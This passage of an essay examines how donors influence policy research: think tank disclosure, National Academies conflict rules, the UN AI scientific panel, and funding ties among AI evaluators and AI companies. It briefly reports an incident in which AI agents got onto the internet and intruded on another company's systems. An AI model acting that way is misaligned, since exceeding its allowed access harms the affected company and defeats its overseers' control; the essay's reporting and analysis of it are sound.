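Quincy has also become less careful with the data. In the 2025 study, it cautioned that none of the figures implied that money had caused anything. In the 2026 announcement, Quincy, which opposed the US war against Iran, suggested that the figures "might explain" why so many think tanks had backed it. It named the American Enterprise Institute and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies among the war's supporters, but neither publishes any donors, so the data can't be used to test the claim for them. Readers can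 use a donor list to see where to look for influence, but an organization with a cause can easily present the list as proof.

### The 2014 dispute over foreign money

The September 2014 New York Times article that raised the suspicion about Norway and the Center for Global Development covered foreign governments' grants to several of Washington's best-known think tanks. The Foreign Policy Research Institute replied that the reporters had confused lobbying with what think tanks do. It argued that lobbying firms often serve a private interest, while most think tanks do research for the public and have volunteer boards and policies on conflicts of interest and peer review. It added that a think tank's reputation is its main asset, and that few would risk it for one donor.

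The reply also warned that Russia and other repressive governments were already citing the article to defend their own rules against "foreign agents". It compared the think tanks to the Times, arguing that it would be unfair to distrust the paper's coverage of Mexico just because the Mexican businessman Carlos Slim owned 8% of it.

The legal distinction between research and lobbying is sound, but it doesn't resolve concerns about funding. A government may well pay for research because readers trust research more than they trust lobbyists. Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics quoted by the Quincy Institute, argues that funding a think tank can be as valuable as hiring lobbyists because the law regulates it less. A firm that lobbies for a foreign government has to register, name the offices it contacted and describe its political activities. A think tank with a grant from the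 same government usually discloses only what it chooses to. Readers therefore rely more on voluntary disclosure when the law separates research from lobbying.

The two sides disagreed less about the remedy than about the problem. The Foreign Policy Research Institute agreed that openness about funding was part of the solution, but also wanted donors to give more core funding. Representative Frank Wolf asked the Justice Department whether think tanks should register as foreign agents. The department gave no public answer, according to the Quincy Institute, but by 2021 at least two nonprofits that took foreign money had registered. One of them employed Freeman, who reports that registering didn't hinder their work.

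The dispute also shows that disclosure does little to protect an organization from suspicion. Four months before the Times article, the Center for Global Development was one of only two US think tanks with five stars from Transparify, but it still came under suspicion. Its defenders could at least point to a public record of who gave what, which the London institute with the Bahraini contract could not do.

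### Disclosure on each paper

Medical journals attach disclosures to each paper, while Transparify and Quincy look for them on the institution's website. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many journals follow, has a standard form for authors to fill in when they submit a manuscript. Authors list all support for the manuscript, however long ago it began, and other relevant ties from the past 36 months, such as grants, consulting fees and shares. The committee also wants authors to state the sponsor's role in designing the study, analyzing the data, writing the paper and deciding to publish it.

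An institution's donor list can leave out the connection between a donor and a particular paper. According to the Quincy Institute, the Heritage Foundation received at least $5.8 million from a Korean weapons maker between 2007 and 2015, and Heritage's experts promoted that company's autonomous weapons system. Transparify gave Heritage four stars in 2014, but its raters had no reason to check whether a Heritage paper about weapons mentioned the company.

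The medical form has a different gap, because it covers only a particular paper and its authors. If the battery donor's $2 million paid for rent and managers, and the other half of the budget paid for the fire count, the analysts might honestly report that the donor hadn't funded the study. The Quincy Institute answers that "money is fungible", meaning that a gift for one purpose frees other money for the rest. It wants think tanks to combine the two methods. Before publishing a report, staff would check it against the full donor list, which would ideally note what the major donors stand to gain. The report would then name any donor who might benefit from its recommendations, even if that donor had paid for something else. The battery institute would need one sentence on the first page to do this.

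The US House of Representatives already requires people who testify before its committees to disclose funding on a form. When Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute testified about a Pentagon program to build swarms of drones, his form listed funding from three military contractors with a stake in the program. But the Senate has no such form, and the Quincy Institute reports that many House witnesses ignore the requirement. Between 2021 and 2024, 34% of the think tank witnesses at the House Foreign Affairs Committee came from organizations that name no donors.

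### OpenAI's grants to policy institutes

AI developers now fund policy research, as governments and arms makers do. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (August 2026) announced grants for 14 projects in the United States, Europe, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. More than 400 people and organizations had responded to OpenAI's call. The grantees will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models, and will report their results in 2027.

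The company has a clear stake in several of the answers. The Tax Foundation will compare ways of taxing an economy in which AI does more of the work. The Abundance Institute will write a framework for US states that need more electricity for data centers. The Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs that AI systems' self-improvement is getting out of control, and criteria for when companies and governments should respond.

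The announcement discloses the funding fairly well. It names the donor, the recipients, the date and the purpose of each grant, and it came out well before any results. By contrast, the public learned late that OpenAI had funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. The announcement doesn't give the amount for each recipient, however. An equal split would give each project about $71,000 in cash, which would hardly make a large think tank dependent on OpenAI but could matter a good deal to a small one.

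It also matters whether the funder or the recipient discloses a grant. The American Enterprise Institute, one of the recipients, does not name its donors. The public knows about its grant because OpenAI chose to announce it, and would have no donor list to check if OpenAI hadn't. The Progressive Policy Institute was more open and reposted a news report about the grants on its own site (*PPI in Semafor*, 2026). Whether readers of the finished papers learn who paid for them will depend on what each institute prints in them.

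The news report *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) points out that the US recipients come from across the political spectrum. The conservative American Enterprise Institute will work with the liberal Urban Institute on its project. This makes it hard to accuse OpenAI of backing a party. But on questions where the company's interest isn't partisan, such as how much oversight AI developers should face, a conservative and a liberal institute with the same donor are under much the same pressure.

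Readers can learn more about influence from the terms of the grants than from the list of recipients. In its call for applications, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), OpenAI asked applicants to name the proposals from its own policy paper that they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". OpenAI welcomed disagreement and says it wants independent groups to test its assumptions. But an institute with a good question about something the paper left out would have had trouble qualifying, so OpenAI helped choose the questions.

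OpenAI pledged $2 million to an international research network in November 2026 (*Supporting research on AI and children's safety*). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026), the research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. Any disclosure should include a promise like that alongside the donor's name.

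### Privacy, harassment and lost gifts

Some donors have decent reasons to stay anonymous. They may not want other charities to ask them for money, or may regard giving as private. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, told the Quincy Institute that it honors any donor's request for confidentiality unless the law forbids it. Brookings refuses anonymity to companies and governments but grants it case by case to individuals and foundations, and in 2023 nine anonymous sources gave it just under $4 million. Similarly, Quincy wants Congress to require disclosure of gifts above $10,000 from companies and governments, but not from individuals.

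This is a reasonable compromise for a think tank whose main worry is arms makers. It would not help the battery institute if its donor is a person with a fortune in gas boilers. An individual donor can have as strong an interest as a company, and the case for privacy weakens as the gift becomes a larger part of the budget.

The risk of harassment is a more serious objection. On Think Tanks calls disclosure a necessity but makes an exception for places where a government might use the information against donors or the groups they support. In February 2025, during a wave of protests against the president, Serbian police raided four civil society organizations in an investigation of their US funding.

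Responsible Statecraft's *US think tanks are the world's least transparent*, from Quincy's online magazine, reports that the same fear led the Center for American Progress in Washington to stop naming its donors in 2025. The center called this a "temporary protective step" and said it was worried that the Trump administration could target it. The next month, after the murder of the conservative influencer Charlie Kirk, President Trump and Vice President Vance suggested that the White House would go after left-wing groups and their funders. Mark Schmitt of New America, another think tank, replied that there is no safety in making concessions to the administration. On Think Tanks published the view that most North American think tanks have no excuse for secrecy. That is probably right about most of them, but the threats that followed suggest that the Center for American Progress had good reason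 to worry.

A group in that position can still disclose something about its funding. The battery institute could report that one individual supplies half its budget, and say whether that person owns shares in companies that make batteries or boilers. Readers would have to take this on trust, but they would at least know to ask about the funder.

The fear that disclosure will drive donors away has the least support. Transparify reported in 2015 that this fear had "not been substantiated". It pointed out that the most open think tanks, taken together, already listed most of the large national and international donors, so those donors evidently didn't mind publicity. Some think tanks even displayed their five stars on their fundraising pages. This is good evidence about foundations and aid agencies, but it leaves out donors who would give only in secret, since they wouldn't appear on an open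 think tank's list. Bahrain's contract with the London institute suggests that such donors exist and can be very generous. An organization that refuses them will lose some money, but refusing may still be worthwhile.

The hardest objection to answer is that a donor list may be too vague to use. The Council on Foreign Relations puts its top corporate members in a single category that starts at $100,000, and the Quincy Institute notes that a gift of $10 million would look the same as one of $100,000. Publishing exact amounts would fix that, but even a complete and exact list may not show what a donor got for the money.

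In 2016 the United Arab Emirates paid the Center for a New American Security $250,000 for a private report on an arms control arrangement that limited its ability to buy drones. Leaked emails published by The Intercept show that the center's chief executive sent the Emirati ambassador the proposal and asked "whether this is what you had in mind". The ambassador later wrote that the report would help push the debate in the right direction. The center had received four stars from Transparify the year before. A full entry listing the donor, amount, date and subject would still have omitted the ambassador's part in the proposal, but a candid answer to the ICMJE's question about the sponsor's role would have included it.

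## The case for screening authors and reviewing drafts

Disclosure leaves readers to judge how far a donor's money has affected a report. The National Academies in Washington try to limit that influence before releasing a report by checking the authors' interests, keeping the sponsor away from the text, and making the authors answer outside experts. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS Council Policy Statement on Objectivity, Independence, and Excellence*, from October 2024, commits the science, engineering and medicine academies to "full autonomy" in developing their advice.

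The argument for screening authors and reviewing drafts is that readers usually can't check the findings themselves. A fire statistician who reads a draft of the battery institute's count has a fair chance of spotting a mistake while the analysts still have time to fix it.

### From request to committee

Suppose Congress doubts the battery institute's count and pays the National Academies for a new study. The study begins with a statement of task, which sets out the questions. Under their current principles, the National Academies refuse work that appears to be advocacy or has a foregone conclusion. They also avoid sponsors who might look like advocates for a particular policy, so the institute's donor probably couldn't have commissioned the study.

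The sponsor still has a say in what the committee studies. Any substantive change to a project needs the agreement of all its sponsors, and reviewers later check that the report covers its task without exceeding it. If Congress asks only about batteries, the committee can't decide on its own to start counting boiler fires halfway through, and the reviewers should object if it tries. The best chance to suggest including boiler fires comes earlier, when one of the Academies' oversight boards may review the proposed task.

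Staff then look for committee members with a range of expertise and views. The battery study might need a fire investigator, a statistician and someone who has designed batteries. According to the National Academy of Engineering, members serve as individual experts and don't represent organizations or interest groups. The Academies announce the proposed names, and the public has 20 days to comment.

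Nominees also fill in a disclosure form. Under the policy that took effect for study committees in September 2021, it covers their relationships, and their publications and public statements on the central issues, from the past five years. These details come from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has studied the policy closely and thinks it is too weak.

### Conflicts and opinions

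Like Bero and Grundy, the National Academies distinguish a financial stake from a known opinion, most recently in their *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). That policy governs the oversight boards. Committees that write reports have a separate policy, but the 2021 study-committee policy that POGO quotes has the same central test and the same $15,000 floor.

The test is whether a decision could "directly and predictably" affect a financial interest. The interest can belong to the member, to a spouse, partner or dependent child, or to an organization with which the member has a current tie. This is how the 2025 policy would treat various facts about a board member whose decision could affect a company that makes batteries:

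| Fact about the member | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Owns $15,000 or more of the company's shares | Takes no part in the decision |
| Owns less than that, or holds the shares through a diversified fund | No financial interest |
| Works for the company now, advises it for pay, or is its expert witness | Takes no part in the decision |
| Has a research grant from it, awarded on merit and without restrictions | No conflict |
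| Recently left its scientific advisory board | Tells the other members, then takes part |
| Is an officer of a nonprofit that has taken a public position on the issue | Tells the other members, then takes part |
| Wrote a recent opinion piece on the issue | Tells the other members, then takes part |

Removing a member from a matter because of a conflict of interest is called recusal. A member with an opinion stays, and the others take the opinion into account when weighing what that person says. This distinction is reasonable because nearly everyone who knows enough about battery fires to be useful will have views on them, and a committee can include people with opposing views and let them argue. It would be odd to handle conflicts of interest the same way, by adding a boiler maker's consultant to offset a battery maker's.

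The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for a worldwide network of academies, similarly says that a panel may need someone with a strong view to balance someone else's, and that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts. The partnership concluded that rigid rules wouldn't work.

This test has no separate rule for lobbying, so the outcome depends on whom the member lobbies for. A member who provides "representation services" to a company with money at stake has a conflict, whether paid or not, and that wording presumably covers the company's lobbyist. But an officer of a campaigning nonprofit only has to tell the other members about that role. A battery maker's lobbyist would have to leave the room, while the battery institute's campaign director could stay and vote, as long as the institute had no financial interest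 in the decision. The 2024 statement bars staff from any activity in which they have a conflict of interest, but a staff member who lobbied for a cause in their spare time might well be allowed to take part too.

This is a large gap for people who worry about campaigns as well as money. The Academies try to address it by balancing their committees, but balance is much harder to check than share ownership. When they announced a provisional committee on the use of monkeys and other primates in research, the Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* pointed out that 10 of the 13 members had used animals in their own research. Only three had expertise in the alternatives, and two of those also used animals. The Institute campaigns on the issue, but the numbers do look lopsided. A career in animal research gives someone both expertise and a point of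 view, and a financial threshold can't separate the two.

The 2025 policy also warns that when a sponsor's employee serves on a board, other members may defer to that person, or outsiders may think the board has given up some of its independence. The risk grows with the employee's seniority and with how much the Academies depend on that sponsor for work in the area. The policy does not ban such appointments but calls for judgment about them.

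The law allows exceptions to the conflict rule. According to CSPI, a consumer health group, Congress required the Academies in 1997 to seek a balance of viewpoints on federally funded panels and to avoid scientists with direct conflicts unless their expertise was essential and unavailable elsewhere. The Academies call such cases "unavoidable" conflicts and disclose them. CSPI later studied how the Academies had chosen their panels and reported "serious breaches" of both requirements.

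### Closed doors and anonymous reviewers

The committee gathers evidence at public meetings that the Academies announce in advance, then deliberates in private. Drafts and review documents stay confidential even after the report comes out. Privacy makes it easier for members to change their minds, and it stops the sponsor from negotiating over each sentence. But it also prevents outsiders from learning what the reviewers objected to and whether the committee agreed to change it.

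The National Academies send the draft to independent experts whose names the committee doesn't know. The reviewers assess whether the evidence supports every finding and recommendation, whether the tone is impartial, and whether the report handles sensitive policy issues with care. A volunteer called a review monitor then decides whether the committee has responded adequately, and sometimes asks for more changes. Finally, the Office of Peer Review must sign off before the sponsor or the public may have the report.

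The monitor is a clever part of this arrangement because the authors have to satisfy someone who didn't write the report. Many organizations ask outsiders to comment on a draft but then decide for themselves which comments to accept.

The Academies may give extra scrutiny to titles, summaries and recommendations for new laws. This makes sense because these are the parts a campaign would most like to influence. But it also gives the Academies' management a way to affect the text, and the Academies get most of their money from the federal government. Their principles allow changes to reports in progress to reflect "external landscapes", a phrase vague enough to cover either a new scientific field or political pressure from the administration.

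The battery institute could hardly afford all of this, since a single Academies study of drug pricing cost taxpayers $1.2 million, or 30% of the institute's yearly budget. But it could copy the cheaper parts. Two outside experts could review the fire count, someone who doesn't work for the institute could decide whether the analysts had answered their comments, and the donor's contract could require that the donor get the report on the same day as everyone else.

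### The pain report and the crops report

People have complained about National Academies panels since at least 1975, when the science writer Philip Boffey published *The Brain Bank of America*, an investigation of panels whose members had corporate interests in the outcome. The Academies had to change their rules because of two more recent reports. The committees for both reports worked under the Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003).

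The first was a 2011 report from the Institute of Medicine, then part of the Academies, which argued for wider access to pain relief while opioid abuse was rising. Nine of the 19 panel members had ties to makers of narcotic painkillers within three years of working on the study, according to reports that POGO cites.

The second, in May 2016, largely cleared genetically engineered crops of causing health or environmental problems. Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University and Tim Schwab of Food and Water Watch, an advocacy group, then examined the panel's 20 members. They found that at least six had financial conflicts that the report didn't disclose, The Chronicle of Higher Education reported in 2017. All six were university researchers with grants or patentable discoveries that linked them to the industry. Krimsky and Schwab found no member with significant ties to groups skeptical of the crops.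 They also noted that Monsanto, DuPont and Dow had each reported giving the Academies between $1 million and $5 million, which the report didn't mention either.

The Academies first defended "our tested and trusted conflict-of-interest policies". They pointed to the rigor of their review process and complained that Krimsky and Schwab had used stricter measures of conflict than the Academies did. That would be a reasonable reply to a charge of breaking the rules, but it is a poor one to the charge that the rules were too loose. Schwab's employer had its own side in the argument, but that doesn't change the facts about the six members' grants and patents.

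The number of conflicts found depends heavily on the definition. The Academies used about 5,500 experts on panels in 2016 and found a relevant conflict in 14, about one in 390. Krimsky and Schwab found conflicts in just under a third of the crops panel's members. Some of the difference must arise because Krimsky and Schwab chose a panel on a commercial subject, but a gap that large suggests that the Academies' definition excluded most of what outsiders would call a conflict.

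Within about a month, the Academies changed their position, agreed to review the policy, and immediately made two changes. The names of panelists with conflicts, which had appeared only on the Academies' website, would now also appear in the published report and in the drafts sent to reviewers. Staff would follow the same reporting rules as panel members. The Academies were also considering a new dollar threshold and whether to count past relationships, according to Taylor in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*.

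Putting the names in the drafts was probably the more useful of the two changes, because a reviewer can look harder at a conclusion after learning that one of the draft's authors has a stake in it. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who reviewed the crops report, told the Chronicle that peer review helps overcome any bias among panel members. "They review things all but to death," she said. But before 2017, reviewers could not learn about an author's stake from the draft.

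Richard Shiffrin, a psychologist who had helped lead an Academies colloquium on trust in science, said that scientists mostly complain that the Academies' reports are too careful. He added that attacking a panel's credibility is a common way of dealing with an unwelcome conclusion. He is surely right about that, and an organization that expects such attacks has more reason to publish its members' interests before they come.

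### The drug pricing report and POGO's verdict

In February 2021 the Academies published a report, requested by Congress, on drugs that companies sell in oversized vials. Patients pay for the medicine that hospitals throw away. The committee recommended that Congress not require drug companies to pay back the cost of the waste.

POGO found that at least seven of the 14 members had undisclosed financial ties, current or past, to drug companies. While serving on the committee, one was working as an expert witness at $875 an hour for Merck, which sells drugs in oversized vials. The report did name two other members with conflicts that the Academies considered unavoidable, so the 2017 reform had worked within its limited scope. In total, at least nine members, a majority of the committee, had ties or conflicts.

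A committee without such ties might have given the same advice. But Congress had paid for a study it could rely on, and after POGO's investigation, a legislator who disliked the recommendation had an easy reason to ignore it.

The Academies adopted their new policy in September 2021, and in December POGO wrote to their president that it fell short. The policy clearly improved on the old one by requiring members to disclose ties from the past five years, not only current ones, but past ties disqualified nobody. Krimsky and Schwab had wanted to abolish the $10,000 threshold below which a financial interest didn't count, but the new policy raised it to $15,000. POGO pointed out that a member could own $14,999.99 of stock in each of an unlimited number of drug companies.

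POGO's more important objection is to the definition itself. The Academies ask whether a committee's work could affect a member's interests, and POGO wanted them to also ask whether those interests could affect the work. A scientist who has relied on one company's grants for years may be reluctant to annoy the company, even with nothing to gain from a particular report. POGO thought the exemption for grants awarded on merit and without restrictions makes this worse, because the scientist needs the next grant regardless of the terms of the last one.

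The battery institute's lead analyst would benefit from this weakness. The analyst owns no shares, has no contract with the donor, and is paid by the institute. A low fire count would hurt the institute only if the donor reacted by leaving, and that harm may not be "direct" or "predictable" enough for the rules to apply. POGO recommended extending the rules to money that reaches researchers through their employers, so that they would cover, for example, a committee member who works for the American Cancer Society if the society receives millions from drug companies.

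Several of POGO's other recommendations would cost little. It wanted the Academies to:

- publish nominees' interests at the start of the 20-day comment period, since the announcements usually contained only short biographies
- require disclosure from people who give presentations to committees
- list in each report the money that the Academies themselves had received from interested companies
- post the file of materials that each committee had used, which POGO had been able to get only by asking and waiting

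The first is hard to argue with. The public can't say much about a nominee's conflicts without knowing what they are.

POGO's most demanding proposal was to exclude anyone with a relevant tie in the past ten years, unless the Academies publicly explained an exception. This could work for a committee on drug packaging, because plenty of health economists have never worked for a drug company. In a field where companies employ or fund a large share of the experts, exceptions would probably become routine, and most of the benefit would come from having to explain them.

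### The UN's scientific panel on AI

AI is such a field, and the UN recently tested these ideas there in public. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who review research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Panel is supposed to be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. Its members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and in March 2026 they elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

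The conflict-of-interest rule became firmer during the negotiations but lost some detail. One United Nations (2025) draft encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. Another United Nations (2025) draft required disclosure but omitted those adjectives. The final resolution requires disclosure of financial, professional and personal conflicts, including any that arise while a member serves.

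The resolution allows at most two members with the same nationality or employer. It bars UN employees but not employees of AI developers. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big US technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. When the UN announced the list, CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* identified two of them as a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at Microsoft.

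UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless described the members as "independent of any government, company, or institution", in remarks published by the United Nations. This seems to confuse independence with a promise to speak only for oneself, which someone can make while still depending on Google for a salary. Under the National Academies' rules, employment by a company with a direct financial interest in the outcome is a conflict, and the employee would need a publicly disclosed exception to serve. Company researchers know things about AI models that outsiders don't, so there may be a good case for such exceptions, and the UN could have made it openly.

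Governments can also create conflicts of interest. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert Russia had nominated.

The resolution doesn't say what should happen after a member discloses a conflict. Oweke, who represented a bloc of developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague text and left the Panel to write its own procedures. The resolution also has no equivalent of the Academies' anonymous reviewers. The Panel may consult outside experts informally, but its own members do the reviewing. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", which protects them from UN interference but doesn't settle who will check them.

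In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticized the Panel's preliminary report, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, for disclosing too little about its funding and its members' interests. The report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from a technology fortune, but gave no amounts or conditions. It included no declarations of members' interests. Other international bodies handle such declarations in different ways. The European Medicines Agency keeps its experts' forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a standing committee review them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues wanted the UN panel to publish everything and to set up a committee with rules on recusal.

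They stressed that they had found no evidence of capture. They also followed their own advice by disclosing that Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed the Panel, and the editors added that their publication had taken money from the Omidyar Network.

One of their complaints was about opinion, though they presented it as a question of method. The preliminary report gave more space to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matched the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. Bengio, for example, is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Under the Academies' 2025 policy, members would only need to tell colleagues about a position like that, unless the nonprofit had money at stake. If the emphasis was wrong, the remedies would be to balance the membership better and publish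 how the Panel chose its topics.

The dispute about money came in September, just after the Panel issued its first short brief on a single topic. The brief covered the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents got onto the internet and intruded on another company's systems. On September 25, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses. According to Ahmed, the UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

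The acknowledgment matters because the UN had presented the Panel as fully independent. But the ties Ahmed reported are to the companies' backers, and whether such ties are conflicts depends on the definition. If a foundation with a large stake in Anthropic gave a panel member a merit-based research grant with no restrictions, the grant would not be a conflict under the National Academies' policy but would be under POGO's. For conflicts the Academies do recognize, their procedure is to remove the member from the matter or explain publicly why they haven't, whereas the UN resolution requires neither.

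In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticized the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argued that the Panel had blamed the AI models for a failure of corporate oversight, and they also objected to the Panel's "structural opacity." An emphasis on the models could suit the companies and their investors. But a panel with no financial ties could also have chosen it, and the brief did trace the agents' behavior to "deliberate corporate choices" and discuss legal liability. Without published declarations, readers can't tell which members had a stake in that emphasis.

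The UN had stricter models to choose from. In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a main committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Up to three people with industry ties could join each working group, which would have limited their influence while still drawing on their knowledge. Under the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), experts on the European Union's own panel may not work for an AI provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. A rule like that would probably have kept the four company employees off the UN panel, but it would not by itself have excluded anyone for a tie to the companies' donors.

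## The case that rules cannot cure dependence on funders

Disclosure, recusal and outside review all rely on someone independent of the donor's money to read the donor list, replace the conflicted analyst or criticize the draft. Suppose the battery donor also funds the sister organization that lobbies for the ban, the university lab where both outside reviewers work, and the fellowship that trained the lead analyst. The institute could still follow all its rules by printing the donor's name on the first page, removing anyone who owned shares, and answering all of the reviewers' comments. But the reviewers would need the donor's next grant as much as the analysts do, and an analyst who resigned in protest would struggle to find another job studying battery fires.

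By choosing whom to fund, this donor decides which groups exist as well as which questions they ask, and so never has to ask for a different number. A researcher who thinks gas boilers are the bigger danger isn't offered a job, so nobody has to overrule them.

### Bak-Coleman's network

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a similar argument about AI evaluators. He was responding to an open letter in which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, urged AI developers to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He mapped the ties among evaluators, charities and developers. In his account, billionaires invest in AI developers and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them.

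One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, and co-founded a forecasting institute. Longview and the institute are both part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and that has funded much of AI safety research.

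Other such moves are easy to find. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes its author's decision to leave a senior research job at the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a well-known report for the same research effort, is now on the technical staff of METR.

Bak-Coleman takes his test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, under which staff imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". He applies the test to the whole network with the names changed, so that the companies become BP and Shell, the charity becomes "Carboniferous Giving", and the evaluators become "Cleaner Futures". He also applies it to tobacco, citing a World Health Organization statement on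 a foundation that Philip Morris funded. Most people would probably trust Cleaner Futures less than a group without those ties, however good its internal rules were.

The comparison with tobacco works well for appearances but less well for the source of the money. In the tobacco case, the company itself paid. Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They were also early investors in Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article reporting that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from it, but that their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz now says that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

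A closer oil comparison would be an early investor in Shell who has come to want much less drilling. It is hard to predict which way such a donor would bias a finding, because the donor would profit from drilling but wants less of it. Bero and Grundy counted a predictable direction of bias as one sign of a conflict of interest. A critic could reply that, in AI, one conclusion would suit both the donor's investment and the donor's opinion, which is that AI is extremely dangerous and a careful company should be the one to build it.

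Bak-Coleman expects the objection that some of these billionaires have given up their stakes and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that his argument is about the structure and whether the public will trust it, not about anyone's intentions. That is reasonable, but it means no individual's good conduct could count against his argument. His map, which he built with a lot of help from AI, also doesn't measure how strong the ties are, so a former adviser and a $20 million grant both count as connections.

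Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, worries more about friendships than donations. METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges credits METR for disclosing this but argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. This is probably a stronger objection to METR than one about money, because METR refuses money from AI developers.

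### What the published figures show

Epoch AI's dependence on its funders is easy to measure because it publishes a list of its larger donations. Coefficient Giving gave it $22,732,096 in October 2026, bringing that funder's total since June 2022 to about $47.8 million in nine grants. The other donations listed with amounts add up to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 96% of the listed money. Its share of Epoch's whole income must be lower, because the list omits donations under $70,000 and gives no amounts for Epoch's paid work for companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Even so, Epoch probably relies on one donor more than the battery institute does, and Epoch's ban on lobbying does not change that.

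According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from employees of Anthropic and 6% from employees of OpenAI. They gave from their personal holdings, with no restrictions on use, and the companies gave nothing. So 38% of Transluce's revenue came from people who worked for two of the companies it might evaluate. The policy doesn't give the number of donors, which matters because one employee is more likely to withdraw support suddenly than forty are to do so together.

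METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its published list of supporters includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and people from the trading firm Jane Street. That is a wider range than Bak-Coleman's pattern would suggest, and Coefficient Giving is not on the list. But the list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether one supporter promised most of the $71 million. It also includes pooled funds without naming their contributors.

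Redwood Research, another AI safety group, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. After the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident the following July, Redwood was one of two outside groups OpenAI brought in to analyze it. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in an interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), that organizations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". This supports the critics' claim that donors decide which groups exist, but it is also the best reply to them, since without those donors OpenAI would have had fewer outside groups to call on.

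These figures show who could apply pressure and roughly how much an organization would lose by resisting it, but they aren't evidence that anyone changed a finding. Lundh and colleagues could compare company-sponsored drug studies with others. That comparison is much harder in a field where a few donors pay for most of the work, so the lack of evidence against these groups isn't very reassuring.

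### Gifts that depend on share prices

AI safety groups may soon have much more money, and a lot of it will come from shares in AI developers. Berger told Smith that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He relied on an outside estimate that the listings would create $370 billion in charitable assets, and assumed donors would spend 10% of that amount each year. The projection covers all causes, and AI safety would get only part of the money.

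Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the listings of Anthropic and another AI company to create the largest charitable organizations in the world.

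Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If a donor still holds Anthropic shares, an evaluation that badly hurt the share price would also reduce what the donor could give to evaluators. Anthropic's listing could eventually weaken this link, because donors can now sell their shares and give cash. But a donor who has sold every share may still feel loyal to the company or have friends there.

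New money could also make donor lists less informative. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic's executives, though Berger insists that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". If Anthropic's staff begin to supply much of Coefficient Giving's budget, Epoch will still list Coefficient Giving as the donor, and readers will have to look up that group's own donors to learn whose money it was.

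### Refusing, committing and spreading the money

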